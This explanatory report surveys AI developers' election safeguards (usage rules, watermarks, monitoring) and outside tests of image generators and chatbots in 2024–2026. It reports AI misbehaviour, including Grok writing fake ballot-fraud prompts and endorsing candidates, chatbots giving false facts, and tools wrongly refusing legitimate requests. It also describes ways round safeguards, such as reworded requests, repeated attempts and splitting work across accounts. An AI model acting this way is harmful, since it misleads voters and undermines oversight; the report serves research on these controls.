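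The rule depends on the scene, regardless of who appears in it, so it covers pictures that a ban on depicting candidates would miss, such as one of masked men outside a polling station. As OpenAI describes it, the rule doesn't cover a realistic picture of a candidate accepting a bribe unless the bribe relates to the vote. A cartoon with the wrong election date can still cause people to miss the vote, and OpenAI says its ban on discouraging participation applies to cartoons as well. A determined user could also ask another company's model to make a cartoon photorealistic.

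### Marks that travel with the file

The two main systems for marking files as AI-made are C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark.

Under the C2PA standard, the software that makes an image attaches a record of how it was made, then calculates a digital fingerprint of the image and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the record. If somebody alters the image, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one. However, the record is stored alongside the image rather than in its pixels, so a screenshot does not copy it.

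SynthID embeds a watermark in an image by making pixel changes that are too small to notice but that a matching detector can recognise. OpenAI describes SynthID and C2PA metadata as complementary, since the watermark can survive a screenshot and the metadata can hold more information. The company was already attaching C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, and in 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT and from its service for software developers. It also previewed a public website where anyone can check an image for the watermark or the metadata.

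That site detects only OpenAI's marks, so a negative result doesn't rule out that another company's model made the picture. OpenAI also acknowledges in the site's FAQ that people can remove the marks, as Bernard notes in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). A positive result is much more informative, as it was for Greg Abbott's picture of James Talarico.

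With both systems, viewers also learn nothing unless somebody checks for the marks. A social platform could check every upload and add a visible label, and OpenAI has offered to work with platforms on this. Until platforms do so consistently, the marks will help journalists more than voters scrolling through a feed. The marks also don't distinguish deception from other uses, so an AI-generated Tooth Fairy in an ad about the cost of living would have the same mark as a forged confession.

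### Monitoring and bans

Of these controls, only account monitoring lets a developer look for patterns across many requests. This matters for text because a message that is harmless on its own may be one of 5,000 variations. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers that look for signs of a violation and a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse. OpenAI has a similar team and publishes reports on the operations it disrupts.

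Classifiers produce many false alarms when violations are rare. If one request in 1,000 breaks the election rules, a classifier might catch 95 percent of those violations and wrongly flag 1 percent of the other requests. Out of a million requests, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 9 percent of flagged requests would be real violations. Automatically banning every flagged user would mostly punish people who had not broken the rules.

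Anthropic said in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) that it usually began enforcement with a warning and that staff carefully reviewed severe measures such as suspensions. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts.

Monitoring also has gaps. An operator can divide the work among several accounts or several companies' models, and a developer can't track text after a user copies it. If the user reaches the model through another company's application, the developer may know only which application sent the request. Anthropic forbids users from coordinating several accounts to avoid detection and from reselling access without permission. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required its approval for services that give other people direct access to its models.

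A ban also does little against someone who needs only one recording. The developer needs a record of bad behaviour before it can act, and by then the user has the files.

### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI already prohibited political campaigning in 2023, when Futurism reported that the company was building a classifier to flag such use. In January 2024, its election-year rules barred people building on its models from making applications for campaigning or lobbying, chatbots that pretended to be candidates, or anything that discouraged people from voting (OpenAI, 2024). The company explained that it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. DALL·E declined requests for images of real people, including candidates.

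OpenAI changed its image rule in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to GPT-4o. Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* quotes the company's statement that it would not block the model from depicting adult public figures. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replaced the blanket restriction with an opt-out. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what people may create. The Decoder also suggests that OpenAI had a commercial reason, because competitors such as xAI restricted image generation less.

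The old rule was easy to apply because a request for a picture of a candidate usually names the candidate, but it was crude because it blocked respectful portraits as well as forged arrest photos. The current rule on likenesses depends on whether a picture could confuse people about its authenticity. That is closer to the actual harm but harder to judge in advance, as the dispute over the NRSC's labelled Talarico video shows.

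OpenAI did not relax its rules on campaigning at the same time. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed in November 2025 lists political campaigning among the prohibited uses. For the 2026 midterms the company described the ban more narrowly, as one on "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and explicitly included images and video. It also refused to run political ads in ChatGPT during the 2026 cycle. (That rule is about what advertisers can pay to show ChatGPT's users. The messaging rule is about what users can make.)

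Several of OpenAI's 2026 election rules would apply if a campaign committee requested the Talarico video, although they don't restore the blanket refusal to depict politicians. Talarico had not consented, the realistic footage could confuse viewers, and the committee wanted to mass-distribute a video attacking a candidate. An obvious parody, such as Ken Paxton's video of John Cornyn dancing, might satisfy the likeness rule but still break the campaigning rule.

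### A speech and two emails

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that explains the formal policy, permits the use of ChatGPT for help with speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. For example, a staffer for a state legislature candidate may ask ChatGPT for a speech on flood insurance, edit it, and give it to the candidate to deliver at a town hall. The staffer may also have ChatGPT summarise a poll on the concerns of retired people and parents, as long as the summary is for internal use.

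The staffer then asks for two emails based on the speech, one for retired homeowners and one for parents, and reads both carefully before sending them. OpenAI's list of banned uses includes segmented campaign messages like these, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". Asking ChatGPT to decide which voters should get which email, or putting a chatbot on the campaign's website to answer voters' questions about the candidate's plan, would also violate OpenAI's rules.

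The emails may contain the same sentences as the speech, but they reach voters differently. A candidate can give only so many speeches, whereas the campaign can email every voter on its list, using a dozen versions of the message. The candidate could even use ChatGPT to tailor one speech for a retirement home and another for a school, and stay within the rules.

OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. In the persuasion experiments, personalisation added little to a chatbot's effect, so tailored emails may not persuade much better than generic ones. The ban on mass emails therefore makes more sense as a limit on volume. The experiments give stronger support to the ban on campaign chatbots, because long conversations had a much larger effect.

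Enforcement is harder for emails than for chatbots. A staffer can ask for "talking points for a visit to a retirement home", paste the answer into an email and send it to 20,000 people. OpenAI would have a record of only one permitted request. A campaign that connects the model directly to its mailing software leaves much clearer evidence, such as thousands of nearly identical requests with different voters' names in them. The rule therefore probably limits automation more than it limits staff who copy and paste the text themselves.

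The word "scaled" also has no numerical definition. OpenAI's examples of prohibited uses include creating campaign emails and posts, with no minimum number, and the restrictions apply to all users, not only campaigns. Read literally, they might prevent a volunteer from using ChatGPT to write one post praising a candidate. Yet OpenAI also says that campaigns may use its tools for "everyday writing" and translation, so a post on the candidate's own page could be considered either prohibited or permitted.

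The larger conflict is with the formal policy, which prohibits "political campaigning" and makes no exception for speeches. Read on its own, that wording seems to rule out the town hall speech. Bernard pointed out this contrast in June 2026, and OpenAI kept the broad phrase when it revised the policy that autumn. The help page resolves most of the conflict by defining political campaigning as scaled messaging. But the formal policy has a dated list of changes, while the help page shows only how long ago it was last edited, so a campaign that relied on the help page could have trouble proving what the page allowed on a particular day.

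### How Anthropic came to allow campaign content

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started with stricter rules than OpenAI has now. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective that June, prohibited promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, including by asking for votes or money. That rule would have barred using Claude to help with the flood insurance speech. Its ban on promoting a position also covered an opinion article about flood insurance that mentioned no candidate.

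Anthropic announced a change to its usage policy on 15 August 2025, effective a month later. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the old rule had seemed appropriate while the risks were unknown, but that users said it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rule prohibited uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved voter and campaign targeting.

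By April 2026 the company was testing whether its models refused too many requests as well as too few. Its election test includes 300 harmful requests, such as ones for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as "creating campaign content". Less than two years earlier, the rules prohibited using its models to write such content.

Anthropic has since revised the policy again. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. This version prohibits fabricated statements and endorsements, false information about candidates or voting, hidden sponsorship, and automated mass messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. It no longer has a separate item on voter targeting, but it restricts some related practices, such as using biometric data to infer people's political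 opinions.

The companies' written rules have therefore moved apart since 2024. The table applies them to four requests from a campaign.

| Request | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for the candidate to deliver | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Accurate emails tailored to groups of voters, reviewed by staff | Prohibited | Prohibited | No specific ban, if they don't conceal their origin |
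| A campaign chatbot that tells voters it is AI | Prohibited | Prohibited | No specific ban |
| An invented endorsement from a real person | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The second row is the least certain because Anthropic doesn't say whether a mass email "conceals" its artificial origin by not mentioning AI. If omission counts as concealment, many ordinary campaign emails written with Claude would need a notice. Otherwise, the rule covers little more than messages actively passed off as written by a person.

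OpenAI's rule limits honest persuasion as well as deception, on the theory that volume is itself a problem. Anthropic now mostly permits honest persuasion. Its approach is easier to defend to a candidate with a small staff who wants help with a newsletter, but it requires the company to judge whether a political claim is false or misleading. That is often disputed, and a model can rarely check the claim against the campaign's own records. OpenAI also prohibits deception, so it must sometimes make that judgement too, but it can object to a mass mailing without deciding whether the mailing is true.

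Anthropic can be more permissive partly because its models don't generate images, audio or video. The company said in *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) that producing only text eliminated the threat of deepfakes. A text-only model can't produce the finished file, but it can write the script a deepfake needs. The remarks that the NRSC invented for Talarico were a few short sentences, which any chatbot could write. Anthropic's ban on fabricated statements would apply to them if the user revealed what they were for.

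### Google, Meta, Midjourney, xAI and ElevenLabs

Google has said more about marking AI content than about refusing to make it. It applies its SynthID watermark across its generative products, and its Gemini chatbot can check uploaded images, audio and video for the watermark. YouTube, which Google owns, has also opened its likeness detection tool to politicians. But when Bernard compared the companies' plans in June 2026, Google's election page described no rules or safeguards to stop people from making deceptive content with Gemini or with its image and video generators, Nano Banana and Veo. Google may have had such rules, but it published less that outsiders could hold it to than OpenAI did.

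Meta's election statement also focused on distribution. It covered labels for AI-generated ads, the use of C2PA to identify AI content in ordinary posts, and action against covert campaigns, but not safeguards for the Meta AI chatbot. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models prohibits using them to create or promote disinformation.

Midjourney, an image-generation company, has perhaps the simplest rule. As quoted by ConductAtlas, it prohibits users from generating images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election. This is broader than OpenAI's rule because it applies at any scale. It would prohibit a watercolour of a local bridge for a candidate's leaflet, even though the image would deceive nobody. As with the likeness rule, the user's purpose is hard to detect, because the request for the watercolour need not mention a campaign.

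xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, was at the other extreme. Bernard found no clear election policy, and cites a San Francisco Standard report that its chatbot would readily endorse candidates. OpenAI said after the 2024 election that it had worked to stop ChatGPT from doing that, even when users explicitly asked.

ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning service used for the New Hampshire robocall, has specific election policies and some related safeguards, according to Bernard. Identifying people is harder for voice services because a request to read a text aloud in an uploaded voice may contain no name. The company therefore has to recognise the voice itself or require proof that its owner agreed. It could do that much more easily for a president than for a candidate for county sheriff.

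Because of these differences, a campaign that OpenAI stops from writing tailored emails could use Claude instead without clearly breaking Anthropic's rules, if the emails are honest.

### The Munich accord and pressure from outside

The companies wrote these rules under some public pressure, but little of it was legally binding. The main industry agreement is the accord signed in Munich in February 2024, which PBS described at the time. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, ElevenLabs and the social network X, but not Midjourney or xAI.

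The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) targets the "intentional and undisclosed" generation and distribution of deceptive content. It therefore has little bearing on an honest campaign email, and arguably not much on a labeled deepfake. It covers "open foundational models" as well as large public platforms, as reproduced in Zefr's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). Signatories made eight commitments: to develop technology such as watermarks and classifiers, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive content, respond to it, share what they learned with one another, be open about their policies, work with civil society, and educate the public.

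Three months after the signing, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had seen too little concrete action. The fullest assessment is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It examined the 27 companies' replies to a 2024 letter from Senator Mark Warner, their contributions to an update for the accord's website, and their answers to the Brennan Center's own questions. About 85 percent gave Warner some information, but fewer than half contributed to the website update, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, the reports addressed about two-thirds of the commitments.

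Some of the answers lacked detail. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe specific measures. Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded every time.

The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, because the accord had no common measures and no provision for independent audits. Its ratings therefore show how well companies reported on their promises, and a company could score well despite weak controls or badly despite strong ones. The assessment cannot show whether the accord prevented any deepfakes.

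Sen. Mark Warner wrote again on 16 March 2026, the week after the NRSC released its Talarico video. His letter went to 17 companies, including Midjourney and xAI, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). He asked AI developers to attach provenance data and prominent visible watermarks to their products' output, and to require the same of companies that resell those products. He also asked them to share detection methods, help news organisations authenticate suspicious media quickly, and find and warn victims of impersonation.

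Almost everything in the letter would help people identify or respond to a fake after somebody had made it. The letter doesn't ask developers to refuse requests for images of candidates or to ban campaign uses. Verified Voting, a non-profit that works on election technology, went further that June. Its *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked companies to adopt restrictions on election-related uses and to commit to the accord for future elections, since the original was written for those of 2024.

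OpenAI's adoption of SynthID and its public checking site match some of Warner's requests, but the company was already working on provenance before his letter, and there is no evidence that he changed its plans. Its 2026 election statement describes marks that people need software to detect, not the prominent visible ones he wanted. OpenAI also supports a Senate bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, that would prohibit knowingly distributing deceptive AI content about federal candidates. As Bernard observes, the bill doesn't appear to impose any duties on the company whose model made the content.

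Companies also face pressure to refuse fewer requests. Bernard describes accusations from the American right that AI models are biased against conservatives, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure its bias. If Republican sponsors make most of the AI attack ads, as the Wesleyan counts suggest, even a neutral rule against such ads will block more Republican requests than Democratic ones.

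## Tests of whether the controls refuse what they are meant to refuse

Test results for a developer's controls depend heavily on which requests the testers send, when they send them and what they count as a refusal.

### The same 400 requests for 18 weeks

The most detailed outside test is *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, by Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025). They sent the same requests to three commercial image services every week for 18 weeks, which let them see the controls change.

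To make the requests realistic, the researchers collected headlines from 31 news sites, some rated reliable and some not, between May and July 2024. They used 25 headlines for each of eight politicians: Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden and four Democrats whom Harris was considering as her running mate, including Tim Walz. If they had too few headlines about a politician, they took one about the presidential candidate of that politician's party and changed the name. GPT-4o turned each of the 200 headlines into a request for a photograph and then wrote a second version of each request. From 4 August to 30 November, they sent all 400 requests to each service once a week, for a total of 7,200 per service.

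| Service | Requests blocked | Share blocked | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (DALL·E 3) | 1,227 | 17% | Removed the politician's name from nearly all the other requests |
| Stability AI (Stable Image Core) | 1,063 | 15% | Blocked almost nothing until late October |
| StarryAI (a modified open-weight model) | 0 | 0% | Did not rewrite requests |

OpenAI's controls kept the politician's name from the image model in about 99 percent of the test's requests, mostly by rewriting requests rather than blocking them. The company said in 2024 that DALL·E declined requests for images of real people, but the service accepted 83 percent of the test's requests, all of which named a politician. OpenAI's software then rewrote the accepted requests before passing them to the image model. Only about 60 of the nearly 6,000 rewritten requests, or about 1 percent, still contained a politician's name,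 and most of those used "Vance" as a first name, as in "a man named Vance".

The rewriting otherwise changed little. A request for a photograph of Tim Walz campaigning among lively crowds became one for an unnamed white male politician doing the same. The average similarity in meaning between original and rewritten requests never fell below 0.92 on a standard measure with a maximum of 1. The figures show that someone who counted only refusals would have missed this rewriting, which was OpenAI's main control. They cover only the requests, so they don't measure how many of the finished pictures still happened to resemble the politician.

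Stability AI's 15 percent average is misleading for a different reason, because it doesn't describe any of the 18 weeks. The company blocked almost nothing until the end of October, when the share of requests it blocked jumped to about 64 percent, 85 times the previous week's figure. That implies a rise from about 3 blocked requests out of 400 to about 256. The heavier blocking lasted until two weeks after the election. Four weeks at 64 percent would produce about 1,024 blocked requests, nearly all of the 1,063 in the table. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's published policy that would explain the jump, and they note that a test in mid-October would have produced a very different result from one a week later.

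After the jump, Stability AI blocked 96 percent of requests about the four nominees and 31.5 percent of those about the other four politicians. A filter for the nominees' names could explain this, since some requests about the other politicians also mentioned a nominee, such as one that had Senator Mark Kelly making a point against Trump. The jump came late, after early voting had begun in many states, and anyone who wanted a fake photograph of Harris could have made one in September and kept it.

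OpenAI's overall block rate was steadier, generally between 15 and 20 percent a week, but whether it would block a particular request was unpredictable. The only request it blocked in every one of the 18 weeks was based on a headline from the conservative outlet Newsmax that accused Harris of staging a coup against Biden. It also often treated the two versions of a request differently. The published figures imply that, for every 100 pairs, OpenAI blocked both versions about 7 times, only one version about 20 times and neither about 73 times. (Greene and colleagues report this as 25 percent agreement, which is roughly 7 out of the 27 pairs with at least one block.) When OpenAI blocked one version, it accepted the other about 60 percent of the time. Stability AI almost always treated both versions the same way.

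The researchers attribute OpenAI's inconsistent blocking partly to the rewriting. If the rewriting removes a candidate's name anyway, inconsistent blocking matters less for candidates' likenesses than for requests with a misleading scene, which the rewriting leaves in place.

### Candidates and ballot boxes

In early 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tried 40 requests on each of four image tools. Half asked for pictures of Trump or Biden in compromising situations, such as Trump in a jail cell. The other half asked for apparent evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation, such as ballots in a dumpster. CCDH (2024) reported that 41 percent of the 160 runs produced a realistic and misleading image.

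| Tool | All requests | Candidates | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft Image Creator | 38% | 0% | 75% |
| DreamStudio | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 28% | 0% | 55% |

(The candidate figure for DreamStudio follows from its other two.)

ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every candidate image but produced more than half of the voting images. Their controls were evidently much better at detecting a president than a false claim of fraud. Zero failures in 20 attempts does not prove that a control is perfect, since a tool that fails 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 independent tests. But the difference between the candidate and voting results is too large to be due to chance.

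The center tested each tool with a plain request and then with an edited version meant to get past the controls, and it counted a failure if either produced a misleading image. ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic images from the plain requests, and all 11 of its failures came from edited ones. The 28 percent figure therefore reflects what a determined user could get, which is much more than a casual user would have got.

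The figures reflect image quality as well as refusals. An image counted only if at least two of three researchers found it realistic and potentially misleading. Stability AI's DreamStudio rarely refused anything but did fairly well because many of its images contained obvious errors. A tool's score can therefore get worse from one year to the next because its image model has improved, even if its controls haven't changed.

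CCDH accused all four companies of failing to enforce their own policies. That is fair for Midjourney, which prohibited attempts to influence an election and still produced misleading images in 65 percent of runs. It is less clearly fair for the other tools' voting images, which the same report says did not appear to violate the companies' policies. Testing a tool against its company's written rules can reveal poor enforcement, while testing it against the tester's own idea of harm can also reveal gaps in the rules. CCDH's headline figure combines both kinds of failure.

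### Public figures at a protest

By late 2025 several companies had relaxed their rules on depicting real people. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports the results for five of them by name:

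- Grok allowed all fifteen.
- Meta AI declined only Taylor Swift.
- ChatGPT allowed about half, including Vance, Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York.
- Google's Gemini had been among the most restrictive, but after an update that October it made realistic images of Trump, Biden, Swift and others.
- Sora, OpenAI's video app at the time, refused unless the person had agreed to let others use their likeness.

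OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and Sora, but in the same week only Sora refused to depict politicians. OpenAI told CJR that very realistic video and audio raised greater concerns about likeness and deception. Sora's controls, however, had weaknesses that the Tow Center's requests did not reveal. Within a day of the app's release, Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-made media, used more sophisticated methods to make deepfakes with it.

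These results measure which requests were accepted, not how dangerous the images were. A picture of a senator at a protest may be false, but it may also be an obvious joke or a harmless illustration. OpenAI's policy already allowed images of adult public figures unless they opted out, so ChatGPT was mostly following its rules when it accepted requests. Its refusals are harder to interpret, because some of the people may have opted out, or the model may have refused requests it should have accepted.

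A model can also accept a request but fail to fulfill it. Grok and Meta AI both produced pictures of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, that didn't look like him. Image models learn faces from their training data, which contains fewer pictures of candidates who are new to national politics. Such a candidate may have some protection that doesn't come from the developer's rules, at least until a newer model learns the face or a user supplies a photograph.

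### Chatbots that reject a claim and tools that illustrate it

In 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested text and images together. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote its August brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, explained the work in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Another member of the team described it in more detail that October (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

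For the text test, the researchers posed as people who believed American elections were rigged, basing these personas on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They put false claims about voting machines, mail ballots and noncitizen voters to six popular chatbots. All six rejected every claim, even when the researchers kept pressing. Norden had expected worse, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. He noticed that the chatbots often praised the user's patriotism while disputing the claim, and thought this might persuade suspicious people better than a blunt correction.

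The details of the answers were less reliable. Half of the responses contained a factual error, a broken link or a misleading citation. A third had factual errors and a third had citation problems, so about a sixth had both. In one answer, Claude correctly explained why a single bribed worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

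A separate test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, supports the main finding. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), no model affirmed misleading claims in English more than 4 percent of the time. Two models gave ambiguous or hedging answers more often: Meta's Muse Spark in 22 percent of cases and Gemini in 18 percent. The Brennan Center's "all six" result is compatible with ISD's 4 percent maximum if failures are rare enough for a smaller test to miss.

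The Brennan Center's researchers first asked chatbots to write 100 image prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, explaining that this would help spread deceptive material. Grok wrote them all, and in one run it noted that election disinformation was not on its list of prohibited activities. In later runs it omitted that remark but still wrote the prompts.

The researchers then used such prompts to request images, audio and video. Every tool they tried produced some convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added realistic details that nobody had asked for, such as official seals and real officials.

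Hendrix and Ahmed don't give a failure rate for each tool, so their finding that every tool produced fakes can't be compared with the 41 percent from 2024. It would be true of a tool that failed twice in 100 attempts and of one that failed 90 times. Still, the contrast between text and images fits the earlier pattern. A chatbot trained on a lot of published fact-checking can recognise a claim about rigged machines, but a request for a picture of a man at a drop box contains no claim to dispute, and the same picture could illustrate an article debunking ballot fraud.

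Partial refusals make the results even harder to count. When the researchers asked a tool from Runway, which makes video and image generators, for a picture of somebody tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. One tester might record this as a success because the picture no longer shows fraud, while another might record a failure because most of the deceptive scene is there. Ahmed considers such substitutions too easy to reverse and prefers an outright refusal in certain cases.

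The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October 2026. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real improvement at only one of the companies behind six image generators, OpenAI. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, but in October it consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. This is independent evidence that the stylization rule OpenAI announced that month worked, at least on these prompts. OpenAI had also made its products more consistent. In the first round, two versions of ChatGPT had applied different standards to the same fake government memo, but in October the faster version drew a cartoon of it and the slower one refused.

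Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. The title's "more willing than ever" seems too strong for these changes. A missing watermark makes a fake harder to recognise but is not evidence of what Gemini will agree to draw. The single changed answer from Meta AI could be chance, since OpenAI's service often changed its response to identical requests in 2024.

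The researchers also asked chatbots whether the fake images were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, sometimes about images they had made themselves. Since 2 August, a California law has required companies to include provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. Norden said that in a follow-up test after that date, only Gemini read this data and improved, and its answers became less confident. The law doesn't require one company's provenance data to be readable by another company's tool.

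### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic's models don't produce photographs, so the company tests their text output. In April 2026, Anthropic published results from three kinds of tests on two models then in service, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The simplest test consisted of 600 single requests, half harmful and half legitimate. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent, or all but one. Anthropic doesn't say whether Sonnet helped with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one. Although Opus had no failures on the 300 harmful requests, its true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as 1 percent.

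The models scored lower when the requests became conversations. Anthropic simulated users who tried to build an influence operation step by step, using tactics such as fake personas and fabricated content. Opus responded appropriately in 94 percent of these tests and Sonnet in 90 percent. The drop makes sense, because each step of an influence operation may look innocent. The Brennan Center's researchers saw something similar. Every chatbot gave them general advice on making content convincing, and most refused only when asked for the 100 prompts.

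In its third test, Anthropic examined whether a model could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, only Opus 4.7 and a model called Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

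Running the test both ways shows whether a model can't do a task or refuses to do it, a distinction outsiders usually can't make. DreamStudio had a low failure rate in 2024 partly because its images were poor. Similarly, a weak language model might seem safe on the autonomous test only because it can't finish the work, in which case refusals would prevent very little. Opus 4.7's refusals blocked tasks it could often have completed. Refusals, and any ways around them, will matter more as models become more capable.

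The models were tested without some of the protections that apply to real customers. Anthropic says its deployed models have extra monitoring and standing instructions that reduce the risk of abuse, so the 90 and 94 percent figures may understate how well the whole system works. OpenAI's removal of names in 2024 shows how large such a difference can be.

### What outsiders and developers each leave out

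Anthropic knows its own policy in detail, can switch safeguards off and can run thousands of tests without having its account suspended. It also chose the requests and decided which responses were appropriate and what to publish. It released the method and data for its separate test of political bias, so others can repeat it. Its announcement of the election tests gives percentages and a few examples, which is too little for an outsider to judge whether the harmful requests were difficult.

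Outside testers have different incentives. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Brennan Center both want companies to adopt stronger safeguards, and a striking failure attracts more attention than refusals do. But they publish examples of the images, so readers can judge whether a fake is convincing. Greene and colleagues limited the effect of such incentives by starting with headlines instead of writing the worst requests they could think of. Their work received support from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

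The tests also differ in whether they measure accuracy. The Brennan Center checked the facts and links in the chatbots' answers, while Anthropic's headline figures measure whether the model helped or declined. A high score for appropriate responses therefore doesn't mean the responses are correct. For example, Claude's answer about the bribed worker would probably pass a test of whether it rejected misinformation, even though it contained a false statement about how officials count votes.

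The most important thing the outside tests fail to measure is wrongful refusal. A tool that refused every request would have scored perfectly in the 2024 CCDH test, but it would have been useless to an election office that wanted a picture for a leaflet on postal voting. Anthropic's set of 600 requests does penalize wrongful refusal, so a model that refused everything would score only 50 percent.

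The headline study contains many requests that would be harmless under most policies, such as one for a thoughtful-looking Josh Shapiro in a professional setting. The meaning of OpenAI's 17 percent therefore depends on which rule is applied. Every block was correct under its 2024 rule against images of real people, but many of the same blocks might be mistakes under its current rule against confusing likenesses. Stability AI's late-October controls were even cruder. They blocked 96 percent of requests about the nominees, so they must have stopped ordinary campaign scenes along with accusations and scandals.

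Nobody has published a comparable figure for OpenAI's cartoons. Ahmed reports that ChatGPT responded to requests about election fraud with illustrations, but not how it would respond if a teacher or local newspaper asked for a realistic image of a polling place. A cartoon inconveniences a legitimate user less than a refusal does, but the total inconvenience depends on how often people with a good reason to want a realistic image get a cartoon instead.

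### From refusals to harm prevented

How much harm refusals prevent depends on what the refused users would have done with the content and on what they do next, so even a perfect measure of refusals would not show it. In August 2024, NPR (2024) used Grok to produce images that looked like security-camera footage of people stuffing ballots into drop boxes. Anyone ChatGPT refused could have done the same with a paid X account.

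A tool that refuses more requests can prevent fewer fakes, because the people it refuses may get them elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people ask a strict tool for a fake to use against voters. It refuses 900, but 700 of those get the fake elsewhere, so the refusals prevent 200 fakes. A laxer tool with the same number of such users refuses only 500. If its users are mostly casual and only 100 of the 500 get the fake elsewhere, it prevents 400. To compare real products this way, researchers would need to know what people do after a refusal, and none of these tests followed real users.

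The number of attempts also matters. If a tool refuses a request 90 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but the changing responses in the 2024 study suggest that repeating a request can produce a different result. Someone forging a photograph needs only one success, since they can post the same image thousands of times. A 90 percent refusal rate would be a bigger obstacle to a campaign of fake personas that needs new text every day.

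Some refused requests would have done no harm. The user might have wanted a joke for friends, or might have posted a fake that nobody saw. Some harmful content gets past the controls because each request for it looks ordinary. The tests also count every request equally, although one convincing announcement that a candidate has withdrawn could do more damage than a hundred pictures of Trump in a jail cell.

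Refusal rates are more useful for comparing versions of the same product. The October tests could detect OpenAI's change because the Brennan Center had kept its prompts from the spring, and only repeated tests revealed that Stability AI had suddenly begun blocking in 2024. Researchers need records that only the developers hold to find out how many real people ask for such content and how persistently.

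## Developers' records of refusals and banned accounts

OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden in the month before the 2024 US presidential election. About a million of ChatGPT's answers that month directed people to CanIVote.org, a site with official voting information.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many people made these requests. Eight thousand refusals a day could come from 8,000 people who each asked once or from 800 who each tried ten wordings. The users' intentions are also unknown, because OpenAI's blanket rule at the time treated a birthday card with Trump on it the same as a forged arrest photo. OpenAI could not see whether a refused user gave up or went to another tool, such as Grok.

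OpenAI also didn't explain what it counted as a rejection. If it counted only outright refusals, and its software blocked real users' requests at the 17 percent rate that Greene and colleagues measured, 250,000 refusals would imply almost 1.5 million requests. The software would have rewritten most of the requests it didn't block.

OpenAI's 2026 election statement includes no such count, even in the update published two weeks before the midterms. A new figure would be hard to compare with the old one because OpenAI has changed its image rules since 2024.

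### How developers judge an operation's reach

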